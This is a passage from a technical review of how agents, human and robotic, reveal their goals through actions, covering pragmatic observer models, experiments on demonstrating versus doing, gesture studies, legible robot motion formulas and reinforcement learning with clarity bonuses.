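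These tests date from 2021, and later work has mostly improved the coding. The original method had to split each message into separate parts when the set of possible messages was very large. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) tests newer ways of matching messages to actions in Markov coding games and of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) considers a sender who receives the message through a limited link and may not get all of it.

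Sokota and colleagues also suggest using the method to communicate secretly with an ally. An opponent who knew the sender's usual policy would see actions occurring with their normal probabilities. In bridge, by contrast, the opponents are entitled to know the code.

### What the partners need

Partners have to agree on the code before the choices begin. In the coin game, three minutes of chat helped, but most pairs used it to agree on a code much simpler than the best one. Partners also need to agree on where the code starts and which choices belong to it. An observer who loses track of the blocks of three will misread every later message, and a helper may read the cook's choice of bag as a signal when the cook just opened the nearer one.

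The observer must also see each choice before he needs the information. If the cook's helper is out of the room when she takes a bowl, he can only narrow the dish down to two, even if he sees everything else. If he has to start work before she lights a burner, the third bit comes too late to help him.

Finally, errors have to be rare enough for the observer to decode the message. If the cook picks the wrong item 5% of the time, all three of her choices will be right in only 86% of meals. With nine two-way ties, she could send each bit three times and the observer could take the majority, which would raise the figure to 98%. Whatever code she uses, a two-way tie can carry at most 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate, and nothing at 50%.

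## Reading an action that may have been meant to inform

A helper who shares a code with the cook can look up what each of her choices means. Otherwise, he has to work it out from the task, and his answer depends on whether he thinks she acted partly for his benefit. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes this reasoning in four levels, each built on the one below. An actor does a task, and a literal observer interprets what she does. A signaller plans her actions with that observer's beliefs in mind, and a *pragmatic observer* interprets her actions knowing that she planned them this way.

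### Four levels of reasoning

The actor at the first level ignores anyone who may be watching. The probability that she behaves in a particular way is

P(D | W, G_I) = the sum over all plans π_I of P(D | π_I, W) × P(π_I | W, G_I)

D is the demonstration, meaning her actions and their results. W is the world, including what each action leads to. G_I stands for her *instrumental* goals, the outcomes she wants from the task itself, and π_I is a plan for reaching them. The second-to-last term is the probability that the plan would produce this demonstration, which can be less than 1 because actions sometimes fail. The last term is the probability that a sensible planner with those goals would adopt the plan.

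The literal observer, O_L, starts with beliefs b about the world and her goals. After seeing the demonstration, he revises them to b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(W, G_I | D) ∝ P(D | W, G_I) × b(W, G_I)

The sign ∝ means that he scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The signaller also has *belief-directed* goals, G_B, which concern what she wants the observer to believe. Her behaviour follows

P(D | W, O_L, G_I, G_B) = the sum over all plans π_B of P(D | π_B, W, O_L) × P(π_B | W, O_L, G_I, G_B)

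This equation has the same form as the first, but her plan π_B takes account of how each action will change the observer's mind as well as the world. Ho and colleagues call this *belief-directed planning*. In their simulations, a step is worth

task reward + β × (b′(w) − b(w))

Here w is the true state of affairs, and the bracket is how much the step raises the literal observer's belief in w. The weight β is how much she cares about informing him. When β is zero, she is an ordinary actor, and the higher β is, the more task reward she will give up to be clear. Over a whole run, the changes in belief add up to his final belief minus his first one. The simulations discount later steps by 5% each, so she gains more by informing him early.

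The pragmatic observer applies Bayes' rule to this signaller:

b′(W, G_I, G_B | D, O_L) ∝ P(D | W, O_L, G_I, G_B) × b(W, G_I, G_B)

He therefore asks what she wants from the task and what she wants him to believe. These levels of reasoning could go on forever, but research on economic games suggests that a few are usually enough to predict what people do.

### One block, two conclusions

The two observers can disagree when the human and robot build a shape from four blocks. A human who wants the tall shape can put her block on top or at the side, but one who wants the low shape can only put it at the side. Suppose the robot gives the low shape a prior of 0.2 and the human puts her block at the side.

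As before, a literal robot's posterior for the low shape is only one third, so it completes the tall one.

A pragmatic robot considers what else the human could have done. If she had wanted the tall shape, she could have put her block on top, which would have made that goal clear without hindering the task. To calculate how often she would have done so, the robot can use a rule from *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). The signaller chooses an action with a probability proportional to the literal observer's posterior for her true goal, raised to the power α. A larger α means a stronger preference for the clearest action. The rule leaves out the task reward, but this does not matter here because both positions are equally good for the tall shape.

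When a human wants the tall shape, the literal posterior for that goal is 1 after she places a block on top and 2/3 after she places one at the side. With α = 1, she would choose the side with probability 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.4.

| α | Chance of choosing the side if she wants the tall shape | Pragmatic robot's posterior for the low shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
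| 10 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

When α is 3 or higher, the pragmatic robot assigns the low shape a higher probability and helps to build it. This human could not get the low shape with a literal robot, but the same action now works because the pragmatic robot accounts for the fact that she could have asked for the tall shape more clearly by putting her block on top. Its inference is correct only if people who want the tall shape actually do that.

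When α is very large, adding further levels changes nothing. A block on top always means the tall shape and a block at the side the low one, so a signaller who plans for the pragmatic robot behaves like one who plans for the literal robot. The signaller and the robot reach a separating equilibrium without discussing it because they start from what each action would mean to someone who expected no signal.

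This way of reaching a shared meaning doesn't help with two identical bags of bread. A literal observer learns nothing from either bag, so a signaller following the rule chooses each one half the time, whatever dish she wants. A pragmatic observer therefore learns nothing from her choice either.

### How people change a task to show it

Ho and colleagues (2016) tested whether people who mean to teach behave like the signaller in this scheme. They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded one because of missing data. Each player moved around a grid with three possible goals. The *do* group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the *show* group earned one that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

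One goal lay above and to the right of the start, and another at the lower right. A player heading for the first could go right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first made it look as if she might want the other goal. On the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the show group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the do group (p < .001). They did this even though their partner would eventually see them reach the goal. The show group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, a difference the model hadn't predicted.

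In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues gave people something more general to teach. When an observer only needs to repeat a route, the best demonstration is usually to do the task well, so they used a grid of coloured tiles and had the partner later find his way through a different layout. The yellow goal was worth 10 points and white tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and blue tiles were each either safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, which lost the player 2 points. Each of the 58 people analysed knew which of the eight possible combinations applied in every round. Half of them just played, while the other half also knew that a partner would watch and that his winnings would be added to their own.

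| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
| Repeat visits to squares | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing walked through several safe colours, stayed on them when a white tile was available, and went back and forth between them (all three differences were significant, p < .01). Someone who only wanted to reach the goal would have little reason to do any of this, so these actions are good evidence that those colours are safe.

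The extra movement took time but lost no points, because the game had no penalty for steps and the showing group mostly kept to safe tiles. The two groups won about the same total reward (p = .80). The signals were efficient in terms of points, but most of the loops would waste effort in a job where every step matters.

To check whether the people showing had simply wandered more, Ho and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, fitted each person's behavior with both the belief-directed model and a simpler version that set β to zero but could still act randomly. The extra terms gave a very large improvement for the show group (p < 10⁻³⁹) but no significant improvement for the do group (p = .15).

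### Taking risks to be understood

In another experiment in the 2020 paper, players had to give up points to behave clearly. They earned 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next square. On some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three quarters of the time, and on others they were weak and worked a quarter of the time. All 80 players knew which kind they had. The 41 in the show group also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind it was.

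A player can demonstrate a strong tile by jumping somewhere harmless and letting her partner count how often the jump works. She can also jump over a red tile, which makes sense mainly if she expects to clear it. Suppose someone just doing the task would take that risk nine times in ten with strong tiles and one time in ten with weak ones. If she tries the jump and lands on the red tile, the failure favours weak tiles by three to one, but her decision to jump favours strong ones by nine to one. An observer who considers both gives strong tiles a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.25 based on the failure alone.

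A signaller should therefore take extra risks only if she expects the observer to consider what she was trying to do. The show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the do group, and their jumps were significantly more likely to be risky. A model that planned for an observer who infers intentions predicted the extra risk, but one that planned for an observer who learns only from results did not.

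A strong tile fails a quarter of the time, so jumping over a red square incurs an average penalty of 2.5 points. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one. By the test for costly signals, the jump was therefore worth taking if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

### How much observers learned

Demonstrations meant to teach helped even a learner that did not account for teaching. Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which recovered the tiles' true values more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it.

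In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues also tested human observers by showing new participants the coloured-tile routes and asking which colours were safe. They told only some of them that the player had been trying to communicate. Watching a player who had meant to show the task multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while being told that the player was communicating multiplied them by only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, those factors correspond to about 86% and 82%.

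When 320 observers watched the jumper-tile routes, demonstrations from the show group more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the player was trying to inform them made no difference (p = .90). Ho and colleagues suggest that telling them could add little, since observers had only two possibilities to choose between and most of the benefit came from the demonstrations themselves. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, an earlier version of the coloured-tile study by Ho, Littman and colleagues, also found that both the player's intention and the observer's awareness of it helped.

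In these tasks, the signaller's effort mattered much more than the observer's sophistication. The intention to inform seems to matter more when an action makes little sense as a way of doing the task. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely in which infants watched an adult switch on a light with their head. The adult's hands were either free or busy holding a blanket. When the adult had first looked at the infants and called them by name, they copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult had ignored them, the experiment detected no difference.

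A literal observer may think the adult used their head to turn on the light by mistake. A pragmatic observer reasons that an adult who is demonstrating something with their hands free must have chosen to use their head, so the head probably matters. If the adult's hands were full, they had no choice, and the observer learns only that the light should go on. Ho and colleagues' model reproduces this pattern, but they built it after the results were known, and infants might behave the same way for a simpler reason, such as copying whatever an attentive adult does.

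### Telling that someone meant to inform

Calling an infant's name is an *ostensive cue*, a sign that the person wants to communicate. In many tasks the signaller gives no such cue, and the observer must rely on her movements alone. Ho and colleagues modelled an observer who was unsure whether the player meant to inform anyone. The modelled observer gave that intention a higher probability when the routes came from people who were showing, by an estimated 0.09 with the coloured tiles and 0.17 with the jumpers. The routes therefore provided some evidence of the intention, but not much.

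Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that people look for movements that quickly show they have no physical purpose. Such movements are *rare*, meaning that someone pursuing a physical goal would hardly ever make them. Repetition is one way to make a movement rare, since waving a hand back and forth leaves everything where it was.

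In their first study, participants watched a moving point that represented a person walking and rated whether the walk was meant to communicate with someone overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative it seemed (r = 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). Adding repetitions also raised the ratings. But when the researchers drew borders, so that the same paths could be ways around obstacles, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. People evidently considered why someone would move that way, and didn't treat every strange path as a message.

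Participants may have chosen "communicative" because they couldn't think of another explanation. To test this, Royka and colleagues asked other people to explain the same paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, and to rate how hard it was to find an explanation. This difficulty had almost no relation to rarity at first (r = 0.10). In the replication, the correlation was 0.38 and its interval excluded zero, but a regression on the same data found no significant effect. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the result.

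Royka and colleagues then filmed a woman making ordinary hand movements, such as wiping her hands, and versions of them that she displaced, repeated or both. They asked participants in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, whether someone else was in the room with her. When the movement was both displaced and repeated, US participants said yes in 95% of trials and Tsimane' participants in 79%. When it was ordinary, US participants said she was alone in 75% of trials and Tsimane' participants in 68%. This is stronger evidence than a direct rating because the question didn't mention communication.

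### A visible goal that the action doesn't achieve

In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that gestures did not seem most communicative when nothing nearby could explain them. This conflicts with the idea that people recognise communication by the lack of a physical purpose. They filmed an actress making 30 gestures, such as drinking from a mug or twisting a puzzle cube. Each gesture appeared in three one-second videos with the same movement, but with the object in her hand, on the table within reach, or missing. Thirty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated how communicative each gesture was and described what she was doing.

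| Where the object was | Average rating (1 to 7) | Descriptions that named the intended action |
|---|---|---|
| In her hand | 4.23 | 98% |
| Near but unused | 5.29 | 85% |
| Absent | 3.87 | 42% |

Gong and colleagues compare two theories. In the *parallel* theory, physical and communicative purposes compete, so evidence against one supports the other. In the *envelope* theory, the communicative purpose contains the physical one. For example, if someone mimes turning a knob to ask a friend to turn it, the friend has to recognise the knob before he can understand the request. The envelope theory predicts the highest rating when the object is near but unused, because the viewer can tell what the action would achieve and see that it isn't achieving it.

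The results fit that prediction. When the object was near or absent, the gestures that more viewers could identify received higher ratings. This finding is only a correlation, and some gestures may be easier to identify because people often mime them. Viewers also decided for themselves what "communicative" meant. Some may have rated how well the gesture got its message across, which would lower the ratings of gestures they couldn't identify.

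The two studies agree that a clear physical purpose makes a movement seem less communicative. The object in the hand had this effect on the gesture, as the borders did on the walking paths. The studies disagree about movements with no visible purpose, partly because their viewers had different things to work out. Royka and colleagues told participants that the communicative movements were established gestures, so participants could recognise a signal without knowing what it meant. A mime has no fixed meaning, so viewers must work out what it means from the movement. Royka and colleagues expect that new gestures must both be recognisable as signals and convey their meaning, and they mention reaching for an object but stopping short of it as one solution. This is close to the arrangement that scored highest in Gong and colleagues' study.

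The results count against the simple rule that people always see a movement as more communicative when it has less physical purpose, but they are compatible with Royka and colleagues' wider claim that people compare possible reasons for a movement. A study that varied both how strange the movement was and whether the object was present would be a more direct test.

Neither account applies easily to goal signalling, because a person working on a joint task has a physical goal. A player who moves right towards her fruit isn't trying to show that the move is useless. If she chooses the clearest of several shortest routes, the observer sees no inefficiency, so people who rated such routes may have relied on the researchers' hint that some players were signalling. A detour gives the observer more evidence, but he may put it down to a mistake or a hidden obstacle. Royka and colleagues point out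 that people often exaggerate a reach to make its target clear, and the exaggeration strengthens the impression of a physical goal.

### When the intention itself has to be recognised

An action can reveal a goal without revealing that it was meant to. If a cook starts with tomatoes, her helper can infer that she wants soup, whether or not he realises that she was thinking of him. If she waits a turn instead, and the recipes and deadline then rule out soup, her waiting also reveals her goal. Recognising her intention to inform him would add nothing in either case, because a literal observer already reaches the right answer.

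Recognizing that an action was meant to inform matters when the message depends on what she chose not to do. The block at the side is strong evidence for the low shape only if the robot thinks she would have used the top to ask for the tall one. Recognition matters even more with a code, since a helper who thinks the cook just took the nearest bag won't try to decode her choice. It can also help an observer learn something general from an action that looks like a mistake, as the infants may have done with the light.

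*Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025) reports a similar pattern in word learning. Listeners drew extra conclusions about a new word's meaning from what the speaker chose to say or point at. They did not draw these conclusions when the movements before the words were not part of a deliberate attempt to communicate.

If the intention has to be recognised, the signaller needs to make it visible. In *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues used a game to study how people do this. Players steered a robot arm over buttons to fly a spaceship. They were occasionally alerted to an alien attack and had to warn a partner, who could see the arm but not the buttons or the alert. The partner did not exist, so players received no useful feedback on their signals.

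The paper's model has four movements, only one of which leads straight to the buttons. Someone who wants to press the buttons always makes that movement, while someone who wants to communicate but hasn't thought about the observer picks any of the four at random. If the observer considers the two purposes equally likely, the direct movement has a probability of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2 of being a signal, and each of the other three is certainly a signal. A signaller who works this out should avoid moving straight to the buttons.

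In the first experiment, the buttons filled only the top half of the screen. The 78 players analysed spent about 2.2 seconds longer in the empty half during ten-second intervals with an alert than during those without one. They made 69% of their signals entirely in that half, and most of those signals involved repeated movements. In the second experiment, the buttons covered the whole screen, so movement in any area could have had a purpose other than signalling. The 77 players analysed then relied on repetition, making about 9.6 more repeated movements in intervals with an alert.

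These signals took time away from pressing buttons, but an unnoticed alert would also have lowered the score. With 12 alerts in a five-minute game, the extra time in the empty half came to about 26 seconds, or 9% of the game. The arm movements could only mean "alert", and players knew that their partner was waiting for that message, so they only had to make the signal recognisable. A cook who wanted to start using the two bags of bread as a code would also have to convey which bag meant which dish.

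## Planning and learning clear behaviour over many steps

The players in the spaceship game had to work out for themselves how to make a signal stand out. A designer who wants a machine to make its goal clear has to give it a measure of clarity and a procedure for finding behaviour that scores well on that measure. Most such measures assume a literal observer.

### Scoring a whole movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa turned legibility into a formula in 2013, and robotics researchers still use it. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, write it as

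legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and f(t) is a weight that favours early moments. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the whole movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. The result is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way. That probability comes from

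P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C(path so far) − C(best route from here to G)) ÷ exp(−C(best route from start to G)) × P(G)

C is the cost, here the length of the path. The weight of goal G is divided by about 2.7 for each unit of length that the path so far adds to the shortest trip to G. The distance already covered is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, and the observer's opinion depends only on where the robot is now.

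On the grid where the target is 5 squares right and 3 down and a rival fruit is 4 squares down, two of the shortest routes score as follows:

| Route | Posterior after move 1 | After move 3 | After move 4 | Plain average | Legibility with early weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right five times, then down | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Down three times, then right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

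Giving more weight to the early moves widens the gap between the routes from 0.19 to 0.31. A move down leaves the posterior at 0.5 here because the formula measures only the detour. The posterior fell to one third when the observer took account of how many good moves each goal offered.

Both routes are equally short, so here the score only breaks a tie. When no efficient path makes the goal clear, maximising the score produces exaggerated movements. Suppose two cups stand 2 units apart, 10 units in front of a robot hand, and the hand reaches for the cup on the right. It can swing out to the right first instead of moving straight to the cup. The table shows the hand's position when it is halfway forward.

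| Distance to the right at the halfway point | Extra path length | Posterior for the right-hand cup at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (straight path) | 0% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 48% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 301% | 0.87 |

However far the hand swings out, it is never more than 2 units further from the left-hand cup than from the right-hand one, so the posterior can't exceed 0.88. A robot that maximised only the posterior would keep swinging further out for smaller and smaller gains.

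To prevent this, Dragan and colleagues subtract λ × C(path) from the score, as *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) notes. In the example, if λ is 0.05 and the posterior at the halfway point is the measure of clarity, the 12% detour scores best of the four. Dragan and Srinivasa also limit how far the path may depart from the efficient one, because very exaggerated movements confused people and made them less confident about the goal. The designer still has to choose λ or the limit, because the formula doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would harm the team.

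Shi and colleagues let the user choose how clearly a robot's movement reveals its target. They generated many curved paths to each target and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (clearest). They then trained two diffusion models, which produce new examples by gradually removing noise. One draws a path with the requested clarity, and the other turns it into movements of a robot arm. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the arm always reached its target. At the clearest setting, its paths were about as clear as those of an earlier method that could produce only clear paths. The paths became steadily more ambiguous as the researchers lowered the setting.

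Shi and colleagues measured clarity with two formulas, one based on the distance from the wrong block and the other on a simple model of an observer. Nobody watched the arm, so the results don't show that a setting of 0.5 looks half as clear to a person as a setting of 1. An adjustable setting is useful when speed matters more than clarity, or when a robot has opponents. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to plan paths for several observers, some of whom the robot is meant to inform and others to mislead. The most misleading path in the paper heads for a decoy before curving towards the real goal.

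### Rewarding each action for what it reveals

Planning a complete path in advance works poorly when actions can fail or a partner can interrupt. Researchers usually model such tasks as *Markov decision processes*, in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability and earns a reward. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then acting as well as possible.

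Faria, Melo and Paiva introduced *policy-legible* decision processes in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022). Their agent works in three stages:

1. It solves the ordinary task once for each possible goal, which gives a Q-value for every action in every state.
2. It uses these values to calculate how strongly each action points to the true goal.
3. It solves the task once more, with that probability as the reward.

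With four goals, the method requires solving five ordinary decision problems. It therefore handles uncertain outcomes with a modest amount of computation, which *Guess what I'm doing* presents as its main advantage over earlier work.

In exchange, the method assumes that the observer judges each action without remembering earlier ones. An agent that revealed its goal on the first step still earns more for being clear on the tenth, so it may keep making detours when nobody is in doubt. The method also replaces the task reward entirely. The task affects the agent's choices only through the Q-values, so the agent can give up any amount of efficiency. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to guarantee that such an agent will reach its goal at all.

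Liu and colleagues' version of the formula also doesn't correct for some goals being closer than others. It sets the probability of goal n to exp(β × Qₙ) divided by the sum of the same term over all goals. On the fruit grid, with a reward of −1 per move and β = 1, moving right gives the target a probability of 0.12, and moving down gives it 0.02. The agent still prefers the clearer move, but these aren't the probabilities that an observer who started with equal priors would assign. The target's probability rises as the agent gets closer to it and farther from the other goals, which gives the agent a reason to stay well away from those goals.

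An agent can instead keep the task reward and subtract a penalty for ambiguity. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, summarise their earlier work on this method, in which the agent ranks its actions by

Q(action) + α × log P(true policy | action, state)

The logarithm is 0 if the action identifies the agent's policy with certainty and −0.69 if it leaves that policy's probability at one half. When α is very small, the penalty only breaks ties. When α is 1, the agent will give up to 0.69 of reward to move the observer from one half to certainty. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) explains that the penalty can change the agent's behaviour only in states where its usual action is also likely under another policy.

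Persiani and Hellström tested this with a simulated agent that walked through tunnels containing obstacles and coloured patches. They trained a separate policy to seek each colour, and the observer had to work out which policy the agent was following.

| α | Legibility | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle | Reward ratio for its own colour | Reward ratio for other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
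| 0 | 0.30 | 99% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 95% | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 92% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The agent made its goal clearer mainly by avoiding colours it wasn't looking for. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased legibility by 0.18 and the failure rate from 1% to 5%. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased legibility by only 0.03 more, but increased the failure rate to 13%.

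*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) scores single actions for a robot that shares control with a person. The robot infers the person's goal and moves so that she can see what it has inferred. To score an action, it divides the action's probability under the inferred goal by its probability under the other goal that fits the action best, then takes the natural logarithm. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the ratio is 3 and the score is 1.1. If they are the other way round, the score is −1.1, which means the movement suggests the wrong goal. The robot can calculate the score at every step, so it can respond when the person unexpectedly changes direction.

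### Keeping track of what the observer believes

An agent that remembers what the observer has seen can stop signalling its goal once the observer has recognised it. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) builds on the observer-aware decision processes that Miura and Zilberstein introduced in 2021. For each possible goal, the agent calculates how the observer would expect it to behave, allowing for occasional poor choices. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the observer's belief about the goal after every step. Its reward can depend on that belief as well as on the state and the action.

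To make the agent legible, Miura and Zilberstein penalise it at each step according to the distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. With two goals, a belief of 0.5 in each is 0.71 away from certainty, and a belief of 0.88 in the true goal is 0.17 away. The penalty almost disappears once the observer is confident, so the agent has little reason to keep exaggerating. The reward doesn't penalise wasted effort, but the designer can add a penalty for it. The relative weight of the two penalties determines whether the agent gives up efficiency to be legible or only uses legibility to choose between equally efficient plans.

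Keeping track of the observer's belief makes planning much harder, because the agent may have to act differently in the same place depending on what the observer thinks. A grid of 100 squares has 100 positions. Tracking beliefs about two goals as well, rounded to the nearest 0.05, would give 2,100 combinations of position and belief, and four goals would give 177,100. Beliefs actually vary continuously, and Lepers and colleagues note that the value of a situation can jump when the belief changes slightly, which rules out some standard shortcuts.

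The main extension covers an observer who can't see everything. The agent knows what the observer has seen, so if two paths are equally short, it can take the one that passes her window. The goal can also change during the task, and the agent then has to correct a belief it encouraged earlier. Any earlier problem in which the observer updates her belief by Bayes' rule can be rewritten in this more general form without changing the best behaviour.

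Two assumptions limit what the method can show about teamwork. The first is that the observer is passive, so the agent values her correct belief itself, whereas cooperative inverse reinforcement learning counts only what that belief leads her to do. The second is that the observer doesn't expect the agent to plan for her. Lepers and colleagues point out that the agent's behaviour will therefore probably not match any that she has in mind. A pragmatic observer, who does expect the agent to plan for her, would draw different conclusions.

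Persiani and Hellström, working with standard planning programs, also considered observers who miss some of the actions. Their example is a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map that lacks the obstacles inside the building. The robot has to choose a route that makes its goal clear on that map, and this takes it over obstacles the commander can't see.

Across nine planning domains, the benefit of clear plans depended heavily on the task. With no penalty for length and an observer who saw everything, plans for moving around a campus became 32% more legible and 10% longer. Plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but more than six times as long, because the agent could keep making its goal clearer by repeating actions. In logistics problems, the chosen plan was three times as legible as the optimal one when the observer saw every action, but only 15% more legible when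 she missed 80% of the details. In intruder detection, there was no gain when she saw everything and a 16% gain when she missed 80%. With a moderate penalty for length, plans were 16% more legible on average and 36% longer. A designer would therefore need to test the method on the actual task before relying on it.

### Learning to be clear in a team

The methods above need a good description of the task in advance. Liu and colleagues instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards, to train a leader that knows which exit to reach and a follower that doesn't. In their opening example, if the leader takes its shortest route, for five steps the follower can't tell which of two exits is the goal, and the pair needs 18 moves in total. A longer but clearer route lets the follower take a shortcut, which reduces the total to 16.

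After each step, the leader receives

task reward + β × (D before the step − D after the step)

D measures how far the follower's belief is from the true goal. Liu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the distributions in the order they write them, the divergence is infinite unless the follower is certain of the true goal. They probably intended the reverse order, which gives −log P(true goal).

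Read this way, making a follower certain about one of four equally likely exits earns a total bonus of 1.39 × β. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. With β = 0.01, the bonus is worth about a seventh of a move, so it can do little more than break ties. With β = 0.1, it is worth about 1.4 moves, enough to justify a short detour. The leader can also take a detour because of the reward both agents receive when they finish.

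A leader that gets a bonus for changing the follower's belief could walk in circles to collect it repeatedly. Liu and colleagues argue that the leader can't gain from this if the follower holds the same belief whenever the leader is in the same state. However, they overlook an effect of discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If one step makes the follower more confident and the next reverses this, the leader gains slightly more than it loses. In their maze, the penalty for moving outweighs this gain, but their claim doesn't hold in general.

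One experiment compared several learning methods in a 10 by 16 maze with four exits, with five or six runs of each. The scores do not include the bonus for clear behaviour.

| Method | Average score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with the clarity bonus | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| Independent Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.2 |
| Value-decomposition networks, which learn a shared team value | 0.49 | 7.8 |
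| Deep Q-network with the clarity bonus | −0.11 | 12.8 |
| SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, with the clarity bonus | −0.19 | 0.8 |

Without the bonus, the follower identified the right exit in fewer than 70% of games and needed almost half the journey to do so. As β rose, accuracy approached 100% and the time needed fell by almost half. The best team used β = 0.01. Raising β to 0.1 made the follower's guesses earlier and more accurate, but considerably lowered the team's score.

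The difference between 0.89 and 0.54 can't be attributed to the bonus alone, because the more successful team also had a follower that explicitly inferred the goal. Comparisons that changed only the bonus showed smaller improvements. The success rate rose from 15% to 20% with SARSA and by 10% with the deep Q-network. The follower also learned the true exit after each game and used it to improve its guesses, so the pair may have developed habits that a new partner wouldn't understand.

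In a harder test, three agents had to reach one of six landmarks. Only the first knew which one, the second could see only the first, and the third could see only the second. The best team with the clarity bonus scored −1.39, compared with −1.88 for the best team without it. Another learning method with the bonus also scored −1.88, so the learning method mattered too.

### A clear leader with an ordinary follower

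Faria, Melo and Paiva ran a more direct comparison in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*. A leader knew the order in which the team had to reach a series of targets, and a follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements. In one condition, the leader acted optimally for the task, and in the other it used a policy-legible decision process. In both, the follower was a program that used Bayesian inference to identify the target and then acted optimally. The researchers first trained a team to do the task well, then kept the follower's policy fixed while the leader learned to be clear.

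In the foraging task, the two agents collected six pieces of food scattered over a grid, and neither could pick up a piece alone. The researchers used seven grid sizes and ran 250 simulations per condition on each, with the same starting positions and targets in both conditions. They removed one run per condition on each of the two smallest grids and five on the 7 by 7 grid because the program failed to register an attempt to pick up food.

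On grids up to 8 by 8, the follower identified each target between half a step and one step sooner with the clear leader. On the larger grids, it saved about 8 to 17 steps per target. The paper's test statistics also give the chance that a randomly chosen run with the clear leader did better than a randomly chosen run with the ordinary one, counting ties as half:

| Grid | Follower identified targets sooner | Team finished sooner |
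|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 57% | No significant difference (38 against 39 steps) |
| 6 × 6 | 61% | 58% |
| 7 × 7 | 62% | 60% |
| 8 × 8 | 72% | No significant difference (54 against 55 steps) |
| 10 × 10 | 76% | 59% |
| 15 × 15 | 79% | 59% |
| 20 × 20 | 75% | 57% |

A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The clear leader helped the follower considerably on the larger grids, but the team's advantage in finishing was much smaller. Both agents still had to walk to the food, and the clear leader often took a longer route to avoid the other pieces. The paper reports p = .08 for the follower's inferences on the smallest grid but calls the difference significant. The test statistic implies a p-value of about .008, so .08 is probably a misprint.

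In the pursuit task, two hunters had to catch seven prey in a set order while the prey ran away. Faria and colleagues ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grids. On the 10 by 10 grid, teams with a clear leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the other teams. Both kinds of team took about 135 steps on the 15 by 15 grid and 315 on the 20 by 20 grid. With a clear leader, the follower still identified the prey sooner on the 15 by 15 grid, but on the 20 by 20 grid it needed about 41 steps per target in either condition.

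Faria and colleagues suggest that in a large space, a leader who takes a detour gives the prey time to gather, while a direct approach keeps them apart. They didn't test this explanation. It fits the results on the middle grid, where the follower understood sooner but the team finished no faster. They propose that a leader should switch to direct pursuit when the prey begin to gather.

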